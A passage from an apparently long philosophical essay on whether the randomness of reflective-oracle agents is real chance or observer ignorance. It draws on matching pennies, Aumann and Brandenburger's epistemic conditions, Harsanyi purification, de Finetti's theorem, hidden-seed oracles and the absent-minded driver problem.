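Player 1 still plays heads half the time, even though heads has the bigger prize, while player 2 mostly plays tails. In general, if player 1 wins *c* when both play tails, player 2 must play heads with probability *c*/(1 + *c*). A prize of 1 gives the ordinary game and a probability of 1/2, while a prize of 1/9 gives a probability of 1/10. Player 1's probability stays at 1/2 whatever the value of *c*. Each player's payoffs determine the other's probability.

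Player 1's prize affects player 2 because E₂ contains player 1's program, which contains the description of E₁, which contains player 1's utilities. Changing the prize therefore changes player 2's program, and with it player 2's information state.

Still, this complicates the idea that the randomness belongs to the agent. Player 2 has no general tendency to play heads a quarter of the time that would carry over to a game against someone else. A realist can accept this and hold that 1/4 is the chance of an event in player 2's decision process, even though its value depends on player 1. Similarly, the chance that a ball lands in a particular slot of a roulette wheel depends on the whole wheel, but it is still the chance of something happening to that ball.

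### Knowing a policy without knowing the act

Suppose player 1 runs player 2's program to find out what player 2 will do. The simulation yields only an independent sample, so it matches the real move with probability (1/4)² + (3/4)² = 5/8. If player 1 knew player 2's policy, it could do better by always guessing tails, which is right with probability 3/4. Even a million simulations would only improve player 1's estimate of the probability of heads, which is 1/4.

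Wyeth and colleagues also assume that players choose independently in their more general games. Given the players' histories, the probability of any combination of moves is the product of the probabilities their policies give those moves, so one player's move carries no information about another's. This independence is a modelling choice. The online post *a correlated analogue of reflective oracles* develops an alternative based on correlated equilibria, in which the players' random choices need not be independent.

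Before it moves, Player 2 can also use the oracle to find its own probability of heads to any precision. It then makes the oracle call that decides its move, and gets an answer it did not learn by studying its own policy.

The realist should distinguish this uncertainty from other kinds that agents can have about their own actions. Zollman (2020), in *On the normative status of mixed strategies*, gives the example of Julie, who will order lunch tomorrow and hasn't yet thought about what to have. She is unsure what she will order only because she hasn't finished deliberating. In Zollman's terms, she has chosen a mixed strategy only if she is still unsure when she finishes. Player 2 is still unsure at that point, because its deliberation ends with a query whose answer it can't foresee.

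An agent may also be unsure what its policy is. In one model that Wyeth and colleagues study, each player has beliefs about everyone's strategy and is correct about its own. They also study an agent that does not know its own strategy and predicts its future actions from a model of itself, which they liken to the way people plan. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* treats such self-ignorance as ordinary uncertainty that evidence can reduce. An agent starts with many hypotheses about the universe, each of which includes the agent itself. If one of them is true, the agent's predictions converge to the true probabilities.

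Suppose such an agent starts out thinking that its policy is equally likely to play heads with probability 1/4 or 3/4, so it predicts heads with probability 1/2. After watching itself play many rounds, it becomes nearly certain that the probability is 1/4, and its prediction settles there. More evidence of the same kind will not move the prediction to 0 or 1. A realist can say that the evidence removed the agent's uncertainty about its policy, but that the policy's choice in each round is still a matter of chance.

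On this view, even a predictor with player 2's code, all its observations and the oracle's complete table of answer probabilities should still forecast heads with probability 1/4. Two copies of player 2 with the same observations and oracle would make different moves with probability 3/8. Neither copy would have malfunctioned, and a predictor that could not tell which one would play heads would not have missed anything in the model.

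Wyeth and colleagues describe a policy whose randomness no machine can remove by picking one of the permitted actions whenever the policy randomises. Suppose that all the machines that can use the oracle are numbered in a list. At step *t*, the policy asks the oracle whether machine *t*, given the history so far, outputs 1 with probability above 1/2. The policy outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If machine *t* is deterministic, the oracle's answer is certain, so the policy is certain to choose the other action. Every deterministic machine on the list therefore takes, at its own step, an action that the policy would never take, so none of them can replace the policy.

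That result strongly supports the realist, since it means the random policies do something in the model that deterministic ones cannot. But it covers only what machines with access to the oracle can produce, so the actions could still be a definite sequence that no such machine generates.

### Why a maximiser would use the required probability

In the game with unequal prizes, player 2 wins half the time whatever it does, so its chance of winning gives it no reason to play heads exactly a quarter of the time.

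Zollman illustrates this difficulty with a traveller choosing between a short flight connection and a long one. If one itinerary has the higher expected utility, booking it is better than tossing a coin. If they are equally good, the traveller may book either one, toss a fair coin, or toss a coin with any other bias. Classical decision theory sometimes permits a coin toss but never requires one, so a maximiser at an exact tie has no reason to choose the probability that the equilibrium requires.

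The view that the randomness belongs to the agent is correct as a claim about the agent's reasons. But the agent that Fallenstein and colleagues describe calls the oracle once and acts on the answer, without choosing a probability. The oracle's answer probability is 1/4 because any other value would violate the definition of a reflective oracle.

This is clearer if player 2 has a preference about ties. The oracle's answers are certain except at ties, so an agent that gets two different answers to the same question knows that it is at a tie. Suppose player 2 asks twice and plays heads if at least one answer is 1. When one action is better, both answers favour it, so player 2 still maximises its utility, but at a tie the rule biases it towards heads.

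If the oracle returns 1 with probability *x*, player 2 plays heads with probability 1 − (1 − *x*)². Player 1's payoffs have not changed, so the earlier argument still rules out every probability of heads except 1/4. A reflective oracle must therefore return 1 with probability *x* = 1 − √(3/4), or about 0.134. Player 2's preference for heads changes the oracle's probability of returning 1 but leaves the probability of heads at 1/4.

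The same mechanism explains the exact ties. Two actions would rarely have exactly the same value for an agent facing a fixed environment, but in this game the oracle's answers create the tie. If player 1's smaller prize rises from 1/3 to 0.34, player 2's old probability no longer makes player 1 indifferent. Under a reflective oracle for the new game, player 2 must play heads with probability 0.34/1.34, or about 0.254, which makes player 1 exactly indifferent again.

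Zollman also considers decision theories under which an agent can strictly prefer a coin toss to one of the actions it might lead to. If the coin selects that action, the agent thinks it is worse off and would like to toss again. Agents that randomise only at ties avoid this problem. Player 2 thinks its chance of winning is one half both before and after the oracle answers, so it has no reason to ask again.

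So the objection does not show that the model is inconsistent, but to answer it the realist must concede that the randomness belongs to the agent only in the sense that the oracle call is part of the agent's decision process. The agent supplies the question, and the oracle supplies both the probability and the answer. Why the probability is 1/4 is then a question about the oracle. In this game the payoffs allow only one probability, but in a game with several equilibria they allow more than one.

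### Chance in the model and chance in the world

Realism about probability is an interpretation of these papers. Neither Fallenstein and colleagues nor Wyeth and colleagues argue for it. The mathematics partly supports this interpretation. Within the model, a reflective oracle's answer to each query has a definite probability, which is a property of the oracle and doesn't depend on what any agent believes. An agent that thought player 2 was equally likely to play heads or tails would therefore be wrong.

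The model also uses coin tosses to represent ignorance. Fallenstein and colleagues represent an agent's uncertainty about the laws of physics and the initial state of the world with a program that picks a hypothesis at random, according to the agent's credences, and then runs it. Wyeth and colleagues use probabilistic machines both for players' subjective uncertainty and for deliberately randomised strategies. Nothing in the mathematics marks whether a coin toss represents chance or credence.

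Suppose player 1 has a credence of 1/4 that its opponent is a program that always plays heads and 3/4 that it is one that always plays tails. E₁ then returns 1 with probability 1/2, as it does against the player 2 who consults the oracle. The two situations give player 1 the same expected utilities but differ in what it could learn. Running the deterministic opponent's code once would reveal its move, while running player 2's code would only produce another sample. This gives the realist a clear sense in which the model contains chance, since it has probabilities that no further information in the model would change.

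The claim that the world contains chance goes further. Fallenstein and colleagues come closest to assuming this when they suppose that a probabilistic machine with the same oracle could compute the laws of physics. They imagine an agent inside a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that update according to local rules, which in this case refer to the oracle. If our world were like that, the oracle's randomness would be part of its physics. But they offer this as a setting for an idealised reasoner, and describe the perfect reasoner of classical theory as an unrealistic first approximation. Zollman, too, sets aside the metaphysics of chance when discussing mixed strategies. A mixing agent needs only some way to make itself uncertain about its own act, such as a coin or a friend who makes the choice.

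Some writers do make the further claim. Several of them appear in a debate about *Chance is in the Map, not the Territory* (Herrmann, ben_levinstein and Mohseni, 2025), an essay on the forum LessWrong. The essay argues that we can keep all the useful reasoning about chances without assuming that chances exist, but it does not deny that they do. In the comments, the reader cubefox compares chances to a vase's fragility. A vase can be breakable even if it never breaks, and calling it breakable does not posit a mysterious force. Another reader, TAG, argues more cautiously that evidence for credences is not evidence against chances, because both may exist.

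The most direct argument from physics is that some versions of quantum mechanics have chance in their basic laws. Herrmann accepts that the essay's reasoning does not rule these theories out. If one of them is true, an agent could get its random answers from a quantum device, and its choice would then be open in the full realist sense, but the choice would not be open if the agent ran the same policy with a deterministic number generator. So this argument could establish that there is chance in the world, but how an agent was built would determine whether its choices involve that chance.

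The philosopher Jenann Ismael's *A Modest Proposal About Chance* defends a different kind of objective probability. It starts from the space of all possible physical states of a system. The probability of A given B is the probability that a system picked at random from region B of this space is in region A or on a path that leads there. One example is the probability that a baseball travelling at 40 miles per hour will break a window. Such a probability need not be anyone's degree of belief. But the definition doesn't require the paths to be random, so someone who knew the system's exact state might still be able to predict what it would do. For an agent, this kind of probability would make 1/4 an objective fact without leaving the act open, so it supports only part of the realist reading.

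In a comment on *Chance is in the Map, not the Territory*, a reader called Noosphere89 argued that game theory needs randomness to avoid infinite loops and reach sensible results, so one cannot treat the uncertainty as merely in someone's head. The comment linked to the paper by Fallenstein and colleagues. The forum now marks the comment as one that Noosphere89 no longer endorses. Noosphere89 also gave an example from physics, in which a classical gravitational field interacts with quantum matter and must therefore contain random noise, but doubted that it describes our universe.

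The argument from game theory is right that two players in matching pennies cannot both foresee each other's definite actions and play the best reply. But a move that no player can foresee may still be definite. Herrmann similarly replies that even if a kind of reasoning requires the world to be a certain way, it does not follow that the world is that way. Herrmann regards reflective oracles as an interesting foundation for game theory, but not the only one. In one established account of mixed strategies, every player chooses a definite action, and the probabilities are the other players' conjectures about it.

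## The view that randomness is only an observer's ignorance

On the subjective reading, player 2 makes one definite move, and player 2's probability of 1/4 is how confident player 1 should be that the move is heads. Aumann and Brandenburger (1995) built a theory of games on this idea in *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium*.

### Mixed strategies as beliefs about definite actions

In their model, each player chooses a definite action rather than randomising, and has a *conjecture*, a probability distribution over what the others will do. A player is *rational* if its action maximises its expected utility given its conjecture, and it *knows* a fact if it gives that fact probability 1. A fact is *mutual knowledge* if every player knows it, and *common knowledge* if every player also knows that every player knows it, and so on without end.

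If rational players know one another's actual moves, those moves form a Nash equilibrium, because each is a best reply to the rest. Matching pennies has no equilibrium in definite moves, so two rational players cannot both know what the other will do. But they can know each other's conjectures about those moves. Aumann and Brandenburger prove that in a two-player game, if the payoffs, the players' rationality and their conjectures are mutual knowledge, the two conjectures form a Nash equilibrium.

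The game with unequal prizes shows how the proof works. Player 1 wins 1 if both play heads and 1/3 if both play tails, and player 2 wins 1 if they differ. Suppose player 2 thinks that player 1 might play either side. Player 2 knows that player 1 is rational, so both sides must be best replies to player 1's conjecture and therefore have equal expected payoffs. This happens only if player 1's credence that player 2 will play heads is 1/4. By the same reasoning, player 2's credence that player 1 will play heads is 1/2. Player 2 could not be certain of player 1's move, because player 1 would know this, expect the winning reply, and want to switch.

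This account removes the puzzle about why a maximiser would play heads exactly a quarter of the time. Player 2 doesn't have to randomise. It may play tails out of habit, and the 1/4 restricts only what player 1 believes. But the theorem doesn't restrict behaviour, since any pair of moves is compatible with these beliefs. It also assumes that players know what their opponents think, which Aumann and Brandenburger defend with a modest example. A car buyer may know the statistics on customers' bargaining that the salesman relies on, and so know what he expects of her.

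With three or more players, the conditions must be stronger, because two of them may disagree about what a third will do. The players must have a *common prior*, meaning that all differences between their probabilities come from differences in their information. Payoffs and rationality must be mutual knowledge, and the conjectures must be common knowledge. Then everyone has the same conjecture about each player, and these shared conjectures form a Nash equilibrium.

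One of their examples shows how players without a common prior can fail to reach a Nash equilibrium. Rowena and Colin play matching pennies while Matt decides whether to bet on the result. The bet pays Matt 3 if the pennies match and nothing otherwise, and declining pays 2. Everyone thinks Rowena and Colin are each equally likely to play heads or tails. But Matt also thinks the pennies will match with probability 3/4, so he values the bet at 9/4 and takes it. All three are rational, and their conjectures and rationality are common knowledge. Yet this is not a Nash equilibrium, because if Rowena and Colin choose independently, the pennies match only half the time and the bet is worth 3/2, less than the 2 Matt would get by declining.

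In the comments on an essay he wrote with colleagues, Daniel Herrmann relied on this theory to answer Noosphere89's objection that game theory needs real randomness. He noted that Aumann and Brandenburger include the players' actions in their description of the state of the world. This resembles treating agents as part of their environment. Some critics had argued that if the state includes a player's action, the player has no freedom. Aumann and Brandenburger answer that players can do whatever they want, and that the state would have been different if they had done something else.

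Herrmann's reply refutes the claim that mixed strategies require chance. But Aumann and Brandenburger give their players beliefs without explaining how a program could compute them while other programs are predicting it too. Fallenstein and colleagues do explain this, so their construction may still need chance even though game theory in general does not.

### How small private differences can look like randomness

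Aumann and Brandenburger credit the idea of definite actions partly to the economist John Harsanyi, who showed in 1973 how players who never toss a coin can appear to randomise. In his technique, now called *purification*, each player's payoffs vary slightly in ways that only that player can see.

Suppose the payoffs in the game with unequal prizes are in dollars. Before playing, each player privately learns of a small bonus that it will receive for choosing heads, whatever the other does. The bonuses are independent, and each is equally likely to lie anywhere from −1 cent to +1 cent. Let *s₁* and *s₂* be the probabilities that players 1 and 2 choose heads, from the viewpoint of someone who cannot see the bonuses.

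Player 2 wins with probability 1 − *s₁* if it plays heads and *s₁* if it plays tails, so it plays heads when its bonus is above 2*s₁* − 1. Player 1 plays heads when its bonus is above (1 − 4*s₂*)/3. Each probability must also equal the probability that the bonus exceeds the cut-off, and solving these equations gives

*s₁* ≈ 0.5025 and *s₂* ≈ 0.25004.

Player 2 therefore plays heads if its bonus is above about half a cent, and player 1 plays heads if its bonus is above about −0.005 cents. Except exactly at a cut-off, each player strictly prefers the move it makes. But player 1 can't see player 2's bonus, so its credence that player 2 will play heads should be almost exactly 1/4. If the bonuses range from −ε to +ε dollars, then *s₂* = (1 + 3ε²)/(4 + 6ε²), which approaches 1/4 as ε shrinks.

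Harsanyi proved that such small disturbances reproduce the mixed equilibria of almost all games that are played once. This result is harder to extend to repeated games. In *Purification in the Infinitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, Bhaskar, Mailath and Morris (2006) study a class of mixed equilibria in which players remember only the previous round. They find that, for almost all kinds of payoff noise, no equilibria of the disturbed game with the same one-round memory converge to any equilibrium in this class as the noise shrinks.

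Purification explains why a population of slightly different agents would look random to an outsider, but not how two agents with the same information could act differently. Player 2 uses its bonus to choose its move, so the bonus is part of its information state, and two copies with the same bonus would make the same move. An opponent who could read player 2's code and bonus would also know that move.

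If the agents that Fallenstein and colleagues describe received random bonuses for their actions, one action would almost always be strictly better, so the oracle would have to answer without randomizing. The agents' unpredictability would then come from the draw of the bonuses, and the equilibrium would fail if an opponent could see them.

### De Finetti's way of doing without chance

An observer who watches player 2 for many rounds will come to expect heads about a quarter of the time. A realist would say the observer has discovered player 2's chance of heads. Under the subjective reading, a theorem by the Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti explains this learning differently.

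An observer's credences are *exchangeable* if the probability of a sequence depends on how many heads and tails it contains but not on their order. For example, an observer who has seen *h* heads in *n* tosses might assign probability (*h* + 1)/(*n* + 2) to heads on the next toss. This rule gives heads, heads, tails a probability of 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/12, and it gives tails, heads, heads the same probability, 1/2 × 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/12. An observer can use the rule to learn from experience without referring to the coin's chance of landing heads.

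De Finetti proved that if an observer's credences are exchangeable for sequences of every length, there is exactly one distribution μ over numbers θ between 0 and 1 such that

probability of a given sequence with *h* heads and *t* tails = ∫ θ^*h* (1 − θ)^*t* dμ(θ).

The right-hand side is what someone would calculate if they thought the tosses were independent and had an unknown chance θ of heads. The example rule corresponds to treating every value of θ as equally likely. Updating on new tosses has the same effect as updating a belief about θ, so the observer reasons exactly as if they were learning a real chance of heads.

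*De Finetti's Gambit* (Schwarz, 2025) sketches a proof. Suppose the tosses we have seen are the start of a much longer sequence, and that we know the proportion of heads in the whole sequence. By exchangeability, every order is equally likely, so the tosses we have seen are like balls drawn from an urn without replacement. When the urn is very large, removing a few balls barely changes the mix of those left, so the draws are nearly independent. In the limit, the proportion of heads takes the place of the chance θ.

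Cole Wyeth pointed out in the comments on the essay that the theorem can fail for sequences with a fixed length. Suppose we know that two tosses will contain exactly one head. Heads-tails and tails-heads are equally likely, so our credences are exchangeable, but no mixture of independent tosses would rule out both heads-heads and tails-tails. Herrmann replied that sequences of this kind always behave like draws without replacement, and that the difference from independent tosses shrinks as the sequence grows.

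Herrmann and colleagues use the theorem to reinterpret everyday talk of chances. When a doctor gives a treatment a 60% chance of success, the figure can summarise credences that were exchangeable between patients and have settled near 0.6 after many results. It need not describe a hidden property of the treatment. The same applies to an observer whose forecasts of player 2's moves have settled near 1/4.

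Schwarz is sympathetic to this programme but thinks its defenders have understated what it gives up. A strict follower of de Finetti has no beliefs about chances, and so cannot say that radium atoms have a half-life. Schwarz therefore thinks the statistician Persi Diaconis and the philosopher Brian Skyrms exaggerate when they claim that we lose nothing by giving up chance. Schwarz proposes a less strict version, in which people have beliefs about chances, some claims about chances are true, and the chances don't change when our beliefs do. These beliefs still reflect symmetries in what we expect to happen. Schwarz suggests that we have such symmetries because our memories are limited. Fifty coin tosses have more than a quadrillion possible outcomes, far too many to store separately, but an observer can summarise its credences with two numbers that describe a distribution over θ.

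Another of Schwarz's criticisms matters more for agents. Suppose sixteen tosses have alternated perfectly between heads and tails, starting with heads. The next toss is surely more likely to land heads than it would be after an irregular sequence of eight heads and eight tails. Exchangeable credences must give heads the same probability in both cases, so Schwarz concludes that ideally rational credences are not exchangeable.

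In matching pennies, an exchangeable observer would never learn to predict an opponent that alternates between heads and tails, while an observer that looked for patterns would soon win every round. A commenter on the essay by Herrmann and colleagues made the related point that credences about coin flips are exchangeable only given certain background knowledge, and may not be for someone who knows how each flip began. If player 2's moves are definite, a credence of 1/4 is a good guide only for someone who cannot find out more. Whether anyone in the oracle model could find out more depends on how the oracle produces its answers.

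### Writing the oracle's answers down in advance

The papers on reflective oracles do not discuss whether the oracle's randomness could reflect only an observer's ignorance, but their definitions are enough to test the idea.

Any reflective oracle, with its table of answer probabilities, can get its randomness from an endless tape filled before any machine runs. The tape holds numbers between 0 and 1, each drawn uniformly and independently. Whenever a machine makes a call, the oracle takes the next unused number and returns 1 if that number is below the query's answer probability and 0 otherwise. Coin tosses can use numbers from the tape in the same way.

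This tape is a *hidden seed*. Each number is used for only one call, so repeated calls still get independent answers. Once the tape is full, no randomness remains, and every answer is fixed, like the result of a die that has come to rest under a cup.

All the theorems of Fallenstein and colleagues still hold after this change, because they depend only on probabilities and independence. Reflectivity depends only on output probabilities, which the tape does not change. The theorem about a single agent compares expected utilities, which also stay the same. The theorem about several agents requires their calls to be independent, and they still are, because each call has its own number. The proof that turns a finite collection of queries into a game needs only the answer probabilities and independent draws for the copy players.

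The result is different if we take the contents of the tape as given. The liar M = 1 − O(M, 1/2) has an answer probability of 1/2, so its output depends only on whether the next number on the tape is below 1/2.

| Next number on the tape | Oracle's answer | M's output | Correct answer, given the tape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1/2 or above | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Given the tape, M outputs 1 with probability 0 or 1. The query is no longer a tie, so a reflective oracle would have to answer it correctly, but this oracle answers incorrectly in both cases. It meets the definition only when we average over all possible tapes.

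Some uncertainty about an oracle, however, is ordinary ignorance. For the machine M = O(M, 1/2), one reflective oracle always answers 1 and another always answers 0. Suppose a seed determines once which of them is used, with probability 0.7 for the one that answers 1. Someone who learned which oracle was in use could predict M perfectly, and that oracle would still be reflective. The 0.7 only describes ignorance about which oracle is in use, because no single reflective oracle could answer 1 to this query with probability 0.7. The post *a correlated analogue of reflective oracles* notes more generally that a mixture of two reflective oracles need not be reflective.

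For the theorem about several agents, it also matters who can read the tape. Suppose player 1 can see the number that will decide player 2's move. By binary search, player 1 can find the answer probability of player 2's query precisely enough to tell whether the number is below it. It then knows player 2's move and can match it every time. If player 2 still plays heads with probability 1/4, player 1's expected payoff rises from 1/4 to

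1/4 × 1 + 3/4 × 1/3 = 1/2.

The two moves are no longer independent, and the agents no longer play a Nash equilibrium. Reading numbers that the oracle has already used does not cause this, because those numbers carry no information about later ones.

The seed must also not correlate the moves of different players. The *mirix stanford report*, on a workshop that Jessica Taylor and five others held in May 2015, comes closest to the idea of a hidden seed. The participants considered a probability distribution over deterministic oracles and required the distribution as a whole to be reflective. A single draw then fixes the answers to all queries, so answers to different queries may be correlated.

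The agents in this version play what the workshop report calls a "joint Nash equilibrium", which need not be a Nash equilibrium. Each player takes account of correlations between the other players' moves but ignores any correlation with its own. For example, if the draw makes Rowena's and Colin's pennies match three-quarters of the time, Matt is right to bet, and neither Rowena nor Colin sees any reason to change. A later post, *finding reflective oracle distributions using a kakutani map*, develops distributions over oracles further and connects them with correlated equilibria.

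The original theorems therefore need numbers that are independent from one call to the next and that no machine in the model can read before the oracle uses them. They do not need physics itself to be random. Some physical theories have the structure of a hidden seed. *Algorithmic Randomness, Exchangeability, and the Principal Principle* (Barrett and Chen, 2025) gives the example of Bohmian mechanics, a deterministic version of quantum mechanics that derives all its probabilities from a distribution over the universe's possible initial states.

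### Whether the hidden seed is chance under another name

A realist can ask whether the seed belongs to an agent's information. If it does, two copies of player 2 that make different moves must have received different numbers from the tape, so they were never in the same information state. The seed argument then only divides one information state into many, and gives no example of identical agents with definite but different actions.

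Aumann and Brandenburger divide players in this way to show that every Nash equilibrium can arise from definite actions. They imagine each player randomising and treat every possible result as a separate *type* of that player, with its own definite action. This is legitimate, but it describes player 2 after the oracle has answered. Players in their model know their own actions, but player 2 does not know its move until the call returns. Before the call, player 2 can't read the number or use it, so the number is not part of player 2's information state.

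Suppose instead that the seed is not information, because nobody in the model has access to it. The realist can then say that the seed does everything we expect of chance. Barrett and Chen describe Skyrms's requirement of *resiliency*, which is that a credence based on a known chance should not change when we learn other facts, unless they bear directly on the outcome. Player 1's credence of 1/4 meets this requirement, and even learning every number the oracle has used so far would not change it. "Ignorance" usually means lacking a fact that someone could find out, and no participant could find out the seed.

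This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the oracle's randomness is like an unread bonus or an unfamiliar opponent, but it does not show that player 2's move is undetermined. There could be a fact about the move that nobody can discover, and the proofs work whether the numbers were on the tape from the beginning or came into existence one at a time.

The subjective reading has its own difficulty, because the tape contains one definite list of numbers and a list does not have a probability of 1/4. If the probability is instead a credence about which list the tape contains, it is unclear why everyone in the model ought to share that credence. Barrett and Chen's answer keeps probability objective without requiring open outcomes. They replace the usual law for a fair coin with one that restricts the whole infinite sequence of tosses. Half of the tosses must be heads in the long run, and the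 sequence must be *algorithmically random*, meaning roughly that no program can find a pattern in it.

They prove that anyone who accepts this law, and whose credences given the law are exchangeable, must assign heads a probability of exactly 1/2 on every toss, whatever the earlier tosses were. This holds even if the sequence is completely definite. The law for the hidden seed would need to be stricter, because a player with a reflective oracle may be able to find patterns that no ordinary program can, and the tape would have to pass every test that such a player could run.

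Whether player 2's move is a matter of ignorance depends on whether the observer is inside or outside the players' world. A programmer who runs that whole world as a simulation, with the table of answer probabilities and the tape stored in a file, can look up player 2's move before player 2 makes it. This causes no contradiction, because nothing in the simulated world responds to what the programmer knows. But if the programmer sent forecasts into the simulation, the liar paradox would return.

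## When one agent faces the same situation more than once

The hidden tape supplies a new number for every call, whereas a fixed seed would repeat the same answer. The difference does not matter for an agent that remembers everything, but it can matter a lot for one that forgets or exists in several copies.

### Kuhn's theorem

A mixed strategy randomises once over whole plans, like a fixed seed, while a behaviour strategy randomises afresh at each decision. Harold Kuhn proved in 1953 that, for a player with *perfect recall*, every mixed strategy has a matching behaviour strategy that gives each outcome the same probability however the other players act, and vice versa.

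*What You Earn from What You Learn* (2026) gives the standard definition of perfect recall, in which a player's information state always determines which information states the player has already passed through and what the player did in each. *Conditional Recall* (2025) lists three requirements that are together equivalent to this definition: players never forget what they did, never forget what they knew, and can always tell past from future.

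Suppose an agent picks left or right, and later picks again. It tosses one fair coin in advance and plans to pick left both times on heads and right both times on tails. To get the same results with fresh randomness, it can toss a coin at the first pick and then repeat that pick. Kuhn's general recipe works the same way. At each information state, the agent considers only the plans that could have brought it there, and takes each action with the probability it has under those plans.

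The recipe fails if the agent forgets its first pick. Its information state is then the same whether it went left or right, so it must use the same probability in both cases. If it tosses a fair coin each time, its picks match only half the time. Suppose the agent wins if its two picks match and an opponent fails to guess the side. A single toss for the whole plan wins half the time against any guess, while fresh tosses can guarantee a win at most 1/4 of the time. The fixed seed is better because both picks use the result of the same toss, even though the agent forgets its first pick.

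In other cases, fresh randomness is better. An agent is *absentminded* if it can pass through the same information state twice without knowing it. A plan gives each information state one action, so an agent that follows a plan must do the same thing on both visits, even if it chose the plan at random. An agent that randomizes afresh on each visit can take a different action the second time.

Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) prove in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* that a single agent can do strictly better by randomising than by following its best definite plan only if it is absentminded, meaning that it can visit the same information state more than once. They credit the proof to John Isbell (1957). If an agent visits each information state at most once, its expected payoff is a weighted average of the payoffs of the actions available there, so it loses nothing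 by always taking the best one. If it can visit a state twice, its expected payoff may contain products such as *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability of taking a given action, and may therefore be highest when *p* is strictly between 0 and 1.

### The absent-minded driver

Piccione and Rubinstein's main example is a driver sitting in a bar, planning her trip home. The second of two motorway exits leads home, which is worth 4. The first leads to a disastrous area, worth 0. If she passes both exits, she spends the night at a motel, worth 1. The exits look alike, and at either one she can't remember whether she has already passed the other.

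She gets 0 if she always exits and 1 if she always continues. If she chooses between these plans by tossing a coin in the bar, or reuses a single seed at both exits, her average is between 0 and 1. She can't get home either way, because that requires continuing at one exit and leaving at the other.

Now suppose she randomises afresh at each exit and continues with probability *p*. She gets home with probability *p*(1 − *p*) and reaches the motel with probability *p*², so her expected payoff is

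4*p*(1 − *p*) + *p*² = 4*p* − 3*p*².

This is highest at *p* = 2/3, where it equals 4/3. Even a fair coin gives 5/4, which beats every definite plan. So while she is planning in the bar, the driver has a reason to randomize, unlike the traveller in Zollman's example, who had no reason to prefer a coin toss to the better flight.

Her reasoning at an exit seems to conflict with this plan. Piccione and Rubinstein first describe the problem for a driver who cannot randomise. Her best plan is to continue past both exits, which earns 1. When she reaches an exit, she thinks it is equally likely to be the first or the second, so leaving seems to be worth 2. She then wants to abandon her plan, even though her preferences haven't changed and she always knew she would reach an exit.

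A similar conflict can arise if she randomises. If she continues with probability 2/3 at each exit, she reaches three first exits for every two second exits in the long run, so at any exit her credence that it is the first is 3/5. Suppose she now reconsiders what to do at this exit and any later one. She prefers to continue with probability 1/3, because this seems to be worth 9/5, compared with 8/5 for keeping to 2/3. But the 9/5 assumes that she used 2/3 at any earlier exit. If she follows the same reasoning at both exits, she earns only 1 on average.

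Aumann, Hart and Perry, in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, deny that there is a paradox. They argue that she controls only her action at her current exit and should treat her behaviour at the other as fixed. If she would continue at the other exit with probability 2/3, leaving now is worth 2/5 × 4 = 8/5. Continuing is worth 2 at the first exit and 1 at the second, which averages 3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1 = 8/5. She is indifferent, so she has no reason to change her plan.

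In their reply to critics, *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997), Piccione and Rubinstein did not accept that this is the only reasonable view. They asked why the driver should treat a change of mind as a single event when she will reason the same way at the next exit. If she can instead commit to a rule for this exit and any later one, the only probability of continuing that she would not revise is 4/9, which gives an average payoff of about 1.19. They took no firm view on how to resolve the conflict, though in the original paper they called commitment to the best advance plan "obviously the normative rule of behavior".

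The view that she controls only one action has the advantage of supporting the plan that earns the most. It also matches how causal decision theory treats other players, since an agent holds the probabilities of their actions fixed while comparing its own.

The calculation can be done for any *p*. The driver reaches the first exit on every trip and the second on a fraction *p* of trips, so she gives them weights of 1 and *p*. Continuing at the first exit gains her 4(1 − *p*) + *p* = 4 − 3*p* compared with leaving. At the second exit, continuing costs her 3. The weighted total is

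(4 − 3*p*) − 3*p* = 4 − 6*p*.

Dividing the weights by 1 + *p* would turn them into credences without changing the sign of the gain. If *p* is below 2/3, the gain is positive and she should always continue, and if *p* is above 2/3, she should always leave. Only at *p* = 2/3 is the gain zero, so that she has no reason to change *p*.

### An oracle for the driver

A reflective oracle can produce this probability without the driver choosing it. Fallenstein and colleagues do not consider forgetful agents, so the program below adapts their construction. At each exit, the driver runs the program A = O(E, 1/2), where an output of 1 means continue and 0 means leave.

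The driver's behavior depends on which outcomes E compares. Suppose E compares continuing at both exits with leaving at both. Dividing the payoffs by 4 to keep them between 0 and 1 gives the motel a utility of 1/4, so E returns 1 with probability (1/4 − 0 + 1)/2 = 5/8. The oracle must then always return 1, and the driver always ends up at the motel. This version of E is computed as if one output determined the choice at both exits, which is what would happen with a fixed seed.

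To model causal reasoning, E should change the action at one exit while the program runs as usual at the other. E therefore calls O(E, 1/2) once to sample what the program does at the other exit, and adds up the gain from continuing at each position:

- If the answer is 0, the program leaves at the other exit. Continuing at the first exit then gets the driver home, for a gain of 4. The program never reaches the second exit, so that position adds nothing.
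- If the answer is 1, the program continues at the other exit. Continuing at the first exit gains 1, because the driver reaches the motel instead of the disastrous area. Continuing at the second exit loses 3, so the total is −2.

Dividing these totals by 4 and putting them into the earlier formula gives (1 + 1)/2 = 1 and (−1/2 + 1)/2 = 1/4. So E always returns 1 if the answer is 0, and returns 1 with probability 1/4 if the answer is 1.

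Let *x* be the probability that the oracle returns 1. Then

probability that E returns 1 = (1 − *x*) + *x*/4 = 1 − 3*x*/4.

If *x* were below 2/3, E would return 1 more than half the time, so the oracle would have to return 1 for certain, which contradicts *x* being below 2/3. If *x* were above 2/3, the oracle would have to return 0 for certain, which is also a contradiction. At *x* = 2/3, E returns 1 exactly half the time, and the tie allows the oracle to randomise. The only reflective answer probability is therefore 2/3.

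This agrees with the driver's own calculation, since 1 − 3*x*/4 equals 1/2 + (4 − 6*x*)/8, which is above 1/2 exactly when the causal gain from continuing is positive. Two independent calls take the driver to the disastrous area with probability 1/3, home with probability 2/9 and to the motel with probability 4/9. The average payoff is 4 × 2/9 + 1 × 4/9 = 4/3, as before.

If this oracle used a fixed seed, the answer probability could still be 2/3, because E makes only one call and its output probability would not change. But the driver would get the same answer at both exits. She would reach the motel two-thirds of the time and the disastrous area otherwise, for an average payoff of 2/3. That is half what she earns with fresh randomness, and less than she would get by always continuing. E's recommendation would be wrong because it is calculated as if her actions at the two exits were independent.

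### Why the best plan survives reconsideration

The advance plan agrees with causal reasoning at an exit, and Jessica Taylor proved in 2016 that the same agreement holds for a large class of problems. In these problems, the world passes through a series of states, and the expected number of steps is finite. In each state the agent makes an observation and acts on its policy, with no memory of earlier observations.

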